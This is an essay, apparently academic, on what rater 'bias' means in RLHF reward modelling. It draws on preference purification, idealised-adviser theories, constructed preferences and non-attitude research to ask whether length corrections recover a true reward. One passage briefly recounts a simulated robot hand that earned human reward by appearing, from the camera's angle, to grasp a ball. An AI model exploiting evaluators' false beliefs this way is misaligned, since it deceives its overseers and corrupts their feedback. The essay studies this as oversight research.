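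Answers A and B are both correct, but a rater could still get facts about them wrong. Suppose a developer gives A to a hundred beginners and B to another hundred, then tests them on the subject. Readers of A get 8 questions out of 10 right and readers of B get 7, but A takes a minute longer to read. Experts might do equally well with either answer. The result depends on who is reading, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Railton makes a similar point about moral properties, which he considers objective but relational.

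A reward is a single number, so to turn one extra correct answer and one extra minute into a margin, someone has to decide how many minutes a correct answer is worth. A student revising for an exam and a commuter reading on a phone would set very different rates, and the test on beginners doesn't measure either rate. If A taught more and took no longer, it would be better on both counts and no one would need to set a rate. As things stand, the facts can show that a rater misjudged how much people learn from A without showing that she was wrong to prefer it.

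### A settled preference that mistakes distort

Perhaps the exchange rate comes from the rater herself. She may have a settled view of what her time is worth, which her labels reflect imperfectly because she is tired or distracted.

Economists have argued over this idea. Traditional welfare economists assumed that people have stable preferences that don't depend on how a choice is presented, and judged policies by how well they satisfied those preferences. Experiments then showed that presentation often affects what people choose. Many behavioural economists responded by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to work out what people would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman called this preference purification. The best-known attack on it is *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016).

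The structure is that of the additive assumption:

observed choice = underlying preference + distortion.

Some of the methods match too. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker imagined a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers contradict one another. The doctor fits a model with extra terms for psychological effects, such as a stronger reaction to losses than to gains. She then sets those terms to their "unbiased" values and uses the adjusted model to choose the treatment. AlpacaEval's length correction does the same with its length term.

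In some cases purification is hard to object to. Suppliers sometimes sell the same electricity under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest because the tariffs are complicated. Infante and colleagues readily call this a mistake. A rater who clicks the wrong button has also made a mistake. But price ranks the electricity tariffs objectively, whatever the customer thinks, and Infante and colleagues deny that most choices have such a ranking.

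Their main example is an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) with coffee mugs. Some students, the sellers, received a mug and then said whether they would sell it at each of a range of prices. Others, the choosers, said whether they would rather have a mug or the money at each of the same prices. Both groups faced the same options, since everyone would leave with either a mug or some cash. The median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers.

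Psychologists can explain the gap, because giving up a mug feels like a loss and losses loom larger than gains. It is also hard to see how being told "this is yours" could be a good reason to value a mug at more than twice as much. So something seems to have gone wrong, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Write v for the true value and b for the bias in each condition:

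7.12 = v + b(selling) and 3.12 = v + b(choosing).

The data determine only the difference between the two biases, b(selling) − b(choosing) = $4.00. If choosing is free of bias, v is $3.12. If selling is free of bias, v is $7.12. If the two conditions err equally in opposite directions, v is $5.12. The same lack of a unique solution let a developer move any function of length between the true reward and the bias.

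If raters who skim prefer answer A and raters who read carefully prefer answer B, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which group is wrong. Many people skim chatbot answers in ordinary use. If A's headings and examples make it easier to skim, the raters who skim may be better judges of what those users will like.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues also question whether there is any v to find. Their argument goes roughly like this:

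1. Purifiers start with choices that depend on context. In a cafeteria, for example, a customer called Joe takes cake if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is.
2. They define Joe's true preference as what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.
3. This gives a usable standard only if his choices would then stop depending on context.
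4. The standard is supposed to be Joe's own judgement, not an outside measure like price. So nothing outside Joe can guarantee that his judgements are consistent.
5. Purifiers must therefore assume that Joe already has the capacity to reason his way to a complete and consistent ranking, and that his ordinary psychology merely gets in the way.

Infante and colleagues metaphorically call this assumed capacity an inner rational agent, trapped in a psychological shell. They object that no known psychology supports it. Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking, but there is no obvious reason why the slow kind should be able to produce a complete set of preferences by itself. It evolved later, apparently to help the fast kind with hard problems.

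They test the third step by imagining SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. If the facts and sound reasoning settle that fruit is better overall, he takes the fruit. If they don't, he feels the same pull as Joe towards whichever is at the front of the counter, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by giving in to it. He could make up a fixed ranking anyway, but it would hardly be one that Joe had all along.

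Inconsistent choices therefore aren't necessarily mistakes, though people may still have settled preferences in some cases. Infante and colleagues claim only that there is no general reason to expect them. If the rater with forty pairs left had unlimited patience, and A's examples were good but unnecessary, she might still find no decisive reason to prefer either response and pick A because it looks more thorough. Length would then have influenced her choice without her making a mistake.

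A model that fits her choices doesn't show a mistake either. Infante and colleagues make this point with the Allais paradox, which involves two choices between gambles:

| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2.5 million, otherwise nothing |

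Many people take the safer gamble first and the riskier one second, which violates the standard theory of rational choice. The doctor's model fits this pattern by assuming that the step from 99% to 100% weighs more than the step from 10% to 11%, and purification then removes the extra weight as an error. But the experimenter told everyone the probabilities, and nobody who has just read "1%" thinks it means something else. So people choose as if they had misjudged the odds when they haven't. Similarly, a rater may choose as if she gave every long answer a bonus of 0.8 without having made any error of that size.

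The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop the standard theory, made the paradoxical choices himself. He then restated the gambles as draws from a hundred lottery tickets, saw that the two choices were equivalent, and changed the second. He felt he had corrected an error. Perhaps he had, but Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

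### Does regret show what Joe really wants?

Hausman replied that none of this requires an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. These ordinary facts seem enough to say that he would really rather have the fruit, and he can confirm or dispute that himself.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer by adding detail to the story. Their Joe cares about his health and his looks, but he also thinks small pleasures matter and a person can stick too rigidly to resolutions. In the cafeteria, when he is hungry, he weighs all this up and chooses the cake. Later, in front of the mirror, he weighs it up again and regrets the cake. But if he had left his money at home and could afford only the fruit, he might have regretted that instead. Calling the cake a mistake means trusting Joe's judgment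 at the mirror over his judgment in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which judgment reflects his true self may not help, since his answer could depend on where he is when we ask.

The rejoinder succeeds against anyone who treats regret as decisive, but partly by changing the case. Hausman's Joe regrets his binges, and Hausman doesn't mention him regretting fruit. If Joe regrets only the binges, whether he is hungry or full, at the counter or at home, then Hausman's reading looks better than the alternative. How often real people are like this is an empirical question.

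A developer could test whether raters have a real preference beneath their mistakes by returning their labels a week later and letting them change their minds. If many switched from A to B and almost none from B to A, that would be some evidence that the original labels overrated A. If they switched equally often in both directions, that would suggest noise, or that the raters had no settled view. The instructions would matter, though, because asking raters to "check for padding" would probably make them switch to B whatever they had thought before.

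### Purification as consistency

Another defense of purification doesn't rely on psychology. We can define Joe's purified preferences as those he would have if his attitudes were consistent with one another but otherwise as close as possible to his actual ones. This definition doesn't depend on how Joe came to have his attitudes, or on there being a flawless reasoner inside him.

Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires choosing fruit and that the choice is up to him, but he intends to choose cake. These attitudes conflict. If we replace his intention to choose cake with an intention to choose fruit, the conflict disappears, and we get Hausman's answer.

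The conflict also disappears if Joe gives up his intention to stay healthy. That too is a single change, so closeness alone doesn't favour fruit. We might reply that his health matters to many of his other plans, so giving up that intention would cause new conflicts. If that doesn't settle the matter, a defender can appeal to the common knowledge that health is usually good for people. This seems reasonable, but the deciding evidence then comes from outside Joe's preferences.

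A rater may say she wants concise answers, agree that response B is more concise than response A, and still pick A. We could make her consistent by changing her label or by dropping her rule about conciseness. A developer who changes the label because concise answers are generally more useful is relying on a view about usefulness. A second rater likes long answers, says so, and always picks the longer answer. If correcting a rater only means making her attitudes consistent, this rater has no length bias to remove.

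The account also loses part of realism's appeal, because the consistent Joe doesn't exist and so his preferences can't be the hidden cause of what the real Joe does. They can be good evidence of what would benefit the real Joe, which may be all a policymaker needs. But a developer who thinks r∗ generated the labels needs something that existed when the rater chose.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest description of such corrections, which they call regularisation. An economist who models unemployment by location has to give every job seeker one home, although some people have two and some have none. She assigns the awkward cases by a more or less arbitrary rule, without claiming to have discovered where those people really live. A doctor could tidy up a patient's survey answers in the same way, and a developer could remove a length trend from a reward. But the developer couldn't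 then claim that B was the better answer all along and that her correction revealed it.

### What would she want if she knew everything?

The third kind of realism uses what the rater would want with better information as the standard, rather than what she wants now. It starts from the fact that we often find out later that we wanted something only because we didn't know enough about it.

Railton's version is the most carefully worked out. He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knowledge of every relevant fact about A's body, mind, history and circumstances. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's position, rather than what A+ wants for himself. Whatever satisfies the interest A+ would want A to have is good for A.

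Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make things worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Another traveller, Tad, has the same illness but happens to want clear liquids. He drinks them and recovers, while Lonnie stays miserable. We can explain the difference by saying that Tad's wants matched his interests better, and this explanation holds even if neither man knew what his interests were. The standard therefore passes Railton's tests of independence and feedback.

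David Lewis defended a related view in 1989. He held that to value something is to want to want it, and that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. These conditions include imagining as fully and vividly as possible what having it would be like.

Such views may not be realist. On Railton's account, facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear liquids good for him, and the wishes of Lonnie-Plus reflect those facts. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a different view, idealising subjectivism, on which the idealised person's attitudes make a thing valuable. The idealised person then has no independent facts about value to discover, and the view comes close to constructivism.

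For answers to questions, it matters a great deal that we ask what A+ would advise, rather than what A+ would choose for herself. A rater who knew everything wouldn't need answer A or answer B, and would presumably choose the shorter because reading either would waste her time. But she might want her actual, less informed self to read answer A for its background and examples.

### Objections to the ideal adviser

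Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. An essay on the web forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, summarises the main objections. One is that a person's outlook changes over the years, so there is a different idealised self for each stage of life, and these selves may give conflicting advice. Another is that we can judge some lives only by living them, but living one life changes how we experience the next, so the verdict could depend on the order in which the idealised self lives them. Having the idealised self forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end would not clearly solve this, because remembering a life among many others is unlike living it, and the process might drive the idealised self mad.

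Railton anticipated part of this. He proposed building up to A+ through a series of small changes in belief, since we often know how one new fact would alter someone's wishes. He admitted that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he called "a big 'if'". He also warned that giving people information can change the interests we are trying to measure.

Something similar happens on a small scale when a rater compares two explanations. If she reads A and its examples first, she already understands the subject when she reaches B, and B seems perfectly clear. If she reads B first, she may find it too brief and be grateful for A. Either way she ends up with the same information, but after reading both she can't judge B as a newcomer would.

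Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that the adviser may have no authority over the person. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of someone who bluntly tells friends about their faults. The adviser must be able to sympathise with the friends to understand fully how this affects them. But the adviser then has different feelings from the blunt person, who may not care what such an adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate cake just because an imaginary version of herself would love it. Rosati also doubted that one adviser could fully appreciate two very different lives and still have enough of a personality to prefer one of them.

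Norlin doesn't think she has shown that such an adviser is impossible, and notes that her arguments apply only to full information. They are much weaker if we ask what a person would want after learning everything she is capable of learning. Beaulieu offers a different defence in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. If we count a person's ideals among her existing motives, the adviser can take account of the kind of person she hopes to become.

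For A and B, I expect the weaker idealisation to be enough. A rater who reads both answers carefully and checks a few facts is still recognisably herself, and she will probably accept the result as her own view, which makes the authority objection less worrying. But a developer who uses this idealisation has to accept that a small amount of extra information corrects only small mistakes. If a rater has a lifelong taste for long answers that only a complete education would remove, ten more minutes of reading and checking won't reveal it as a bias.

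### Raters who are wrong about what happened

Error is easiest to define when a rater has a false belief about what an AI system did. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but seemed to be holding the ball. People rewarded it because they wanted a grasp and thought they had seen one.

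Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose giving the credit to what the rater believed had happened. They assume that she cares about certain features of the behaviour and gives each a fixed weight. Let Rᵢ be the weight of feature i, λᵢ the amount of it that is really there, and εᵢ the amount that she believes is there. Then

true value = sum of Rᵢλᵢ, and feedback = sum of Rᵢεᵢ.

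The error in her feedback is therefore the sum of Rᵢ(εᵢ − λᵢ), so each false belief contributes to it in proportion to how much she cares about the matter.

If a developer knows what the rater believes, he can often work out her weights. In one example, a child called Alice scores four stories, which differ in how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral instruction they contain. Her scores are −3, 1, 0 and 4. The only weights that fit are −2 for rule-breaking, +2 for non-linear storytelling, +1 for scariness and −1 for moral instruction. The developer can then predict how much she would like stories she has never seen.

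The method can recover from some mistakes. Suppose a rater judges programs but never notices security flaws. Her feedback then contains no information about how she values them, so a reward that favours flaws fits it as well as one that penalises them. If she recognises a flaw in just one additional program, the developer can learn her weight for flaws, even though she still misses the flaw in another.

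For A and B, suppose the rater cares only about how many different examples an answer gives, and values each at 0.2. She believes that A has three and B has none, so A leads by 0.6. In fact A tells the same example three times in different words, so the true margin is 0.2 and the bias is 0.4. Correcting the mistake lowers the predicted share of raters who pick A from 65% to 55%, but A still wins. This calculation doesn't require counting words or assuming that length is irrelevant.

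The calculation depends on the assumption that her weights are correct and only her beliefs can be wrong. If she knows that A repeats itself and likes it anyway because repetition helps her remember, she has no false belief to correct. Lang and Forré assume that true values exist. They also point out that anyone can fit the framework trivially by using "goodness" as the only feature. Any taste the developer dislikes would then count as a false belief about goodness, and he would already have to know the true values to spot the error. The method separates mistakes from tastes only when the features are plain matters of fact, such as whether a hand is holding a ball.

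Raters can also be wrong about what the system will be able to do later. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. One video in each pair showed a faster drive that would be dangerous if the car copied it imperfectly, and the other showed a more cautious one. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video.

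The people who had seen the crash leaned more towards cautious driving than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the third group didn't differ significantly from either of the others. The researchers removed inattentive participants, which left 46 people in each group, and analysed only answers given with extreme confidence.

As in the mug experiment, an opening that has nothing to do with the options changes people's choices. But how well the car can drive is a fact that can be checked, and the mug experiment had nothing comparable. If the car handles fast routes safely, the crash video misled people, and if it doesn't, the other video did.

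Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should ideally have accurate beliefs about what the trained system will be able to do. In a simulation with artificial raters, they varied how error-prone the system was and how error-prone the raters thought it was. Accurate beliefs gave the best results at three of the four levels of error. The researchers recommend showing raters a representative sample of the system's behaviour before labelling begins, and warn that showing a selective sample would manipulate the raters.

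### What "bias" would mean for A and B

Suppose that beginners learn a little more from A, as in the test above, but the rater consistently prefers B after reading both answers carefully, because she finds A tedious. Suppose also that a fully informed version of her would know that she will need A's background for her work next month, and would want her to read A anyway.

If quality is independent of opinion, bias is the part of the 0.6 that comes from words that don't help the reader. The developer can estimate it by cutting sentences from A and testing more beginners. She may find that most of the extra 250 words help, but she still won't have a true margin until someone decides how much weight to give the reader's time.

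If the standard is the rater's settled preference, the true margin is negative and the bias is more than 0.6. Subtracting 0.8, as the simple regression did, then puts the answers in the right order. If the standard is her informed preference, the true margin is positive, the bias is less than 0.6 and may be zero, and the same subtraction puts them in the wrong order.

Whether a rater has a length bias can depend on which standard we choose. Suppose another rater prefers A, has overlooked nothing in it, and would still prefer it after reflection or if she knew everything. Judged by her own preference, settled or informed, she has no length bias, and subtracting 0.8 from her margin would create an error. We could still say she overrates A only if we held that answers have a quality independent of what she wants.

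## Are preferences made by the act of asking?

A rater's settled or informed preference can serve as a standard only if she has one or would arrive at one. Many psychologists think that people often have no preference between two options until somebody asks. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), introduces this view with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says that "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic sides with the third, at least for complex or unfamiliar choices.

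If raters create their preferences by labeling, a label can't misreport a preference, because none existed beforehand. It is then unclear what a length bias could distort.

### Two claims with one name

"Constructivism" can mean a claim about psychology or a claim about value. The psychological claim, which experiments can test, is that people assemble a preference when they have to give one, using whatever the question brings to mind.

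The philosophical claim is that value depends on what follows from some standpoint or procedure of valuing, and that there is no further fact to discover. John Rawls held that the right principles of justice are the ones people would agree to under fair conditions, without knowing their own place in society. In Sharon Street's version, a person has a reason to do something if that follows from their other values and the facts.

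The psychological claim that people form their preferences when asked doesn't entail the philosophical claim that preferences are the only source of value. A patient may have no view about two operations until her surgeon describes them, and the surgeon's wording may sway her, but her preference doesn't determine which operation would keep her alive longer. Likewise, a rater might form a preference for answer B on the spot even though beginners learn more from answer A. The entailment also fails in the other direction, since someone's preferences could be stable and still be the only source of value.

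Philosophical constructivists can also allow for mistakes. People invented the rules that define baseball's strike zone, but an umpire can still be wrong about whether a pitch passed through it. On Street's view, a rater who cares only about learning makes a mistake if she picks A because she wrongly thinks it teaches more.

The psychology still matters to Street's view. If the rater's values also shift with the wording of the question, the rater may have no stable values from which a verdict on A and B could follow. This is less of a problem for Rawls's view, because his procedure doesn't depend on what anyone feels when asked.

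Slovic moves from the claim that preferences are unstable towards a stronger one when he writes of decision analysis that "truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome". That may be right, but unstable preferences alone don't establish it.

### The same person, two rankings

Slovic's best-known evidence comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with roughly equal expected values. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it.

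Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask a higher price for it. Yet 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Students rarely chose the riskier bet and then asked more for the safer one. They didn't seem indifferent between the bets, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted them.

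Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with 14 students who played for real money and could revise their answers twice. Six reversed every time they chose the safer bet, and five did so sometimes. The experimenter then tried to talk 11 of the students out of their contradictions. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion. Three changed theirs only after the experimenter explained how someone could keep taking their points by trading the bets back and forth. The other two refused to change anything.

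Lichtenstein and Slovic think the two questions set off different mental processes. People setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, which favours the riskier bet. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the chances of winning count for more.

They also tested whether a single true preference plus random slips could explain the answers. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safer bet, and suppose that each question has its own rate of slips. The four combinations of choice and price then determine p(1 − p), which came out at 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in the three experiments. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. Slips around an evenly divided preference should produce both kinds of reversal equally often, but the two kinds made up 42.5% and 3.1% of the answers.

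This result rules out a single ranking with random error, but not a single ranking with a consistent bias, which is what debiasing methods assume. Later experiments traced nearly two-thirds of reversals to "overpricing" of the riskier bet. But as Slovic points out, "overpricing" only means that people's prices were higher than their choices implied, not that the choices were true and the prices biased. The mug experiment left the same question open.

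Repeating the same questions doesn't necessarily reveal the conflict between a person's choices and prices. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student had chosen the safer bet on all three occasions. He had also priced the riskier bet higher each time, at 500, 650 and 550 points, while always pricing the safer one at 400. His choices and his prices each ranked the bets the same way every time, but the two rankings were opposite.

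Developers ask some raters to compare answers and others to score them one at a time. Suppose a rater prefers answer B to answer A when she sees them side by side, but gives A an 8 and B a 7 when she sees them separately. Reward models trained on her comparisons and on her scores would rank A and B differently, even though each fit its data correctly.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

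Even when someone's answers are consistent, they may not come from a preference she already had. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers and said whether they would pay that many dollars for each product. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy one.

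Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The students apparently had little idea what the keyboard or a cordless trackball was worth to them, yet over 95% of them valued the keyboard more.

In a second experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. When they later named their own prices, the first group asked for about 40 cents on average and the second for about 60. Both groups sensibly asked for more money to hear longer noises. An economist who saw only one group's prices might conclude that its members had a fixed dislike of noise and were reporting it accurately.

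A reward model can fit a rater's labels just as well if she had no preference before she began labeling. Once she has picked a few long answers, she may keep picking them to be consistent.

A third experiment, in which people ranked the noise among other nuisances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream, gives realists some support. The random starting number changed people's prices but not these rankings. Perhaps they had a stable sense of how unpleasant the noise was and made up only how to convert it into dollars. But a reward model also has to convert preferences into numbers, because it needs the size of the margin between A and B as well as their order.

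### Answers without opinions

Some answers may not reflect any preference, even one formed when the question was asked. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical political question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had guessed.

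If people had been changing their minds gradually, their answers should have matched less well after four years than after two. But on a question about the government's role in housing and electric power, their answers matched about equally well over both periods. Converse concluded that a small group had firm opinions and the rest were answering more or less at random. Psychologists and political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

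*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) interprets the same interviews differently. It rejects the conclusion that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, arguing that people can hold an attitude and still give varying answers. Someone who mildly favours public housing might say yes in one interview and no in the next.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to RLHF in *Position*. They argue that developers have worked hard on combining raters' preferences without first checking whether the labels express preferences at all. In their notation, a rater's hidden preference between two answers can be 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means she has none. The additive assumption has no equivalent of ∅, because r∗ always has a value.

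They place labels on a range from no information about the rater's values to a great deal:

- **Non-attitude:** the rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- **Measurement artifact:** her answer reflects a fault in the process, such as a misread scale.
- **Constructed preference:** she puts a judgement together from whatever stands out at the time. It tells us something about her values but may not carry over to another setting.
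- **Genuine preference:** her answer reflects a real attitude, although that attitude may not be fully settled.

To tell these apart, a developer can repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or check whether the rater answers related questions consistently. But consistent answers can reflect a genuine preference about a different quality from the one the developer meant. For example, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may pick A every time, while the developer meant something closer to "useful to a busy reader".

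### What the repeated ratings show

Ghafouri and colleagues applied these tests to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people chat with language models and rate the answers on a scale of up to 100. The researchers found 44 cases where a person gave the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One person gave a polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

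The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. For example, someone gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers counted this as a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

We can't infer from these shares how common non-attitudes are, because every case was one where the person had been inconsistent. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They couldn't for the greeting, but PRISM participants often see several models' replies together, so they could have scored a plain greeting lower because it appeared beside a warmer one.

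The second dataset is from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline prompts. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and found three. In 71% of cases a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

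The subject made a large difference. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 24% of cases for the reactor prompts but only 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Raters may lack a stable view mainly when they don't know enough about the subject to form one.

### Does dropping inconsistent raters find the signal?

If some labels carry no information, one remedy is to drop the people who produce them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters in PluriHarms flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points.

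Their detailed results point to smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half flipped the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, close to the published 18.6%, but no developer would make both changes at once.

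An effect of 11% could still matter. Less consistent raters tended to give lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that the inconsistency isn't just symmetric noise. If a developer drops inconsistent raters and they also tend to be the lenient ones, she may be changing whose views count instead of cleaning up the data.

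The answer depends partly on what "inconsistent" means. The researchers measured how much a person's ratings varied across all the prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. For example, five prompts about self-harm might range from prevention to detailed methods. One rater might give all five a 90 because of the subject, while another gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because of what each one asks for. If their other ratings vary equally, the second rater counts as less consistent, although she may have read the prompts more carefully.

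Random answering could also produce the observed pattern. Someone who answers at random across the whole scale will average about 50, which seems lenient when most people would say 70 and harsh when most would say 20. A developer could check how the inconsistent raters judge harmless prompts. If they rate those prompts higher than other people do, random answering is a good explanation. If they rate them lower as well, they are probably more lenient, and dropping them leaves a stricter group.

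The raters' backgrounds don't settle the question. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter doesn't obviously exclude a particular group. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. All the traits together explained only about 2% of the variation, so people can evidently be lenient for reasons these surveys didn't measure.

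Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering of this kind produces a better reward model.

### Is a changeable answer a weak preference?

Economists have a less drastic way to treat inconsistency. In a random-utility model, the value a person places on an option varies from one occasion to the next, and how often she picks it shows how strongly she prefers it. In the Bradley–Terry model, which is of this type, a rater who picks A over B 75% of the time values A about 1.1 units more than B on average, and her sometimes picking B is consistent with that preference.

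Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. But they object that the model does not distinguish between a rater who is torn between two good answers, one who has no view, and one who is reacting to the wording.

The share also depends on the mix of occasions, just as a rater's true score depended on how often she saw the longer answer first. A random-utility model can summarise any mix of hurried and careful choices, but the developer has to choose which mix to use.

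### Can practice settle a preference?

The economist Charles Plott, who had tried hard to eliminate preference reversals in laboratory experiments, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and good incentives to find out what they are, and that inconsistent answers come from inexperience.

Slovic reports some support for this. Two teams of economists eventually eliminated preference reversals by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But people who lose money whenever they contradict themselves have a reason to become consistent whether or not they discover anything. A student can escape the trading trap by changing either the price or the choice.

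A better test is whether people who start from different prices end up at the same one. Ariely and colleagues tried this with the unpleasant noise. Over nine rounds, the groups that had started from 10 and 50 cents came no closer together. The researchers then had 53 people consider either 10 cents or a dollar before bidding against one another to be paid to hear the noise. Bids within each market converged, but on a price that depended on the arbitrary number people had considered. For a minute of noise, bids averaged 67 cents in the 10-cent markets and $2.11 in the dollar markets.

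Nine rounds of noise may be too few to test Plott's hypothesis, which could still be right about things that people buy every week. But raters, unlike shoppers, usually never learn whether the option they picked would have helped them. Labelling more pairs therefore makes them better at labelling without giving them the feedback Plott had in mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, for instance when the other is obviously wrong. Many labels are of this kind, so the concern matters little for a large part of what reward models learn. The concern remains for A and B, which are both correct and differ mainly in how much they include.

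### Keeping only what every framing supports

If no way of asking is neutral, we could rely on the judgements that stay the same however we ask. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel worked out this idea for economics in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They describe each choice by the options on offer and the frame, meaning any feature of the situation that affects the choice but shouldn't affect how we judge the person's welfare. They count option A as better than option B only if the person never picks B when both are available, whatever the frame.

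Suppose we add answer C, which is 150 words long and wrong, and ask one rater in three ways:

| Way of asking | A or B? | A or C? | B or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, in a hurry | A | A | B |
| Side by side, with ten minutes | B | A | B |
| One at a time, with scores | A | A | B |

Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks A and B above C but does not rank A against B. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked.

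An unranked pair is different from a tie. Suppose B+ is B with a typo corrected. The rater prefers B+ to B however we ask, but replacing B with B+ may not change any of her choices when the alternative is A. If A and B were tied, she would have to prefer B+ to A. A reward model gives every answer a single number, so it can only rank two answers or tie them. No set of scores can therefore represent this rater's judgements exactly, even before we consider bias.

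A developer could use a range of margins instead of a single one. If different ways of asking put A's lead anywhere between −0.2 and 0.6, the labels don't support training the policy towards either answer. She could leave the starting model's odds of writing A or B unchanged and train only on pairs whose whole range falls on one side of zero.

The drawback is that one odd frame is enough to leave a pair unranked. With enough frames, including some very confusing ones, almost every pair would be unranked. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. That seems reasonable for a rater who thought C was correct. Discarding every hurried choice is harder to justify, because a rater in a hurry may still understand both answers.

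Like the classical true score, the rule also can't detect a taste for length that is present every time we ask.

### A and B without a neutral question

Suppose hurried choices put A ahead by 0.6, and unhurried choices put B ahead by 0.2. The difference is 0.8, the same amount that the simple regression subtracted as length bias. A realist who trusts the unhurried choices can say that haste added 0.8 to A's true margin. If there was no preference before the question, 0.8 is just the difference between two ways of asking, and subtracting it replaces the hurried answer with the unhurried one.

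The developer may have good reasons to give raters ten minutes. Perhaps her users read slowly and pay for their answers by the word. Slovic and two colleagues recommended that survey designers work like architects, who build something they can defend, rather than like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. As with regularisation, the developer can defend her choice but can't present the result as a discovery.

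On this view, raters can still make mistakes by miscounting A's examples or going against their own standards. A developer could correct such labels without assuming a hidden reward, but she would need to know the raters' reasons, which she can't learn from word counts.

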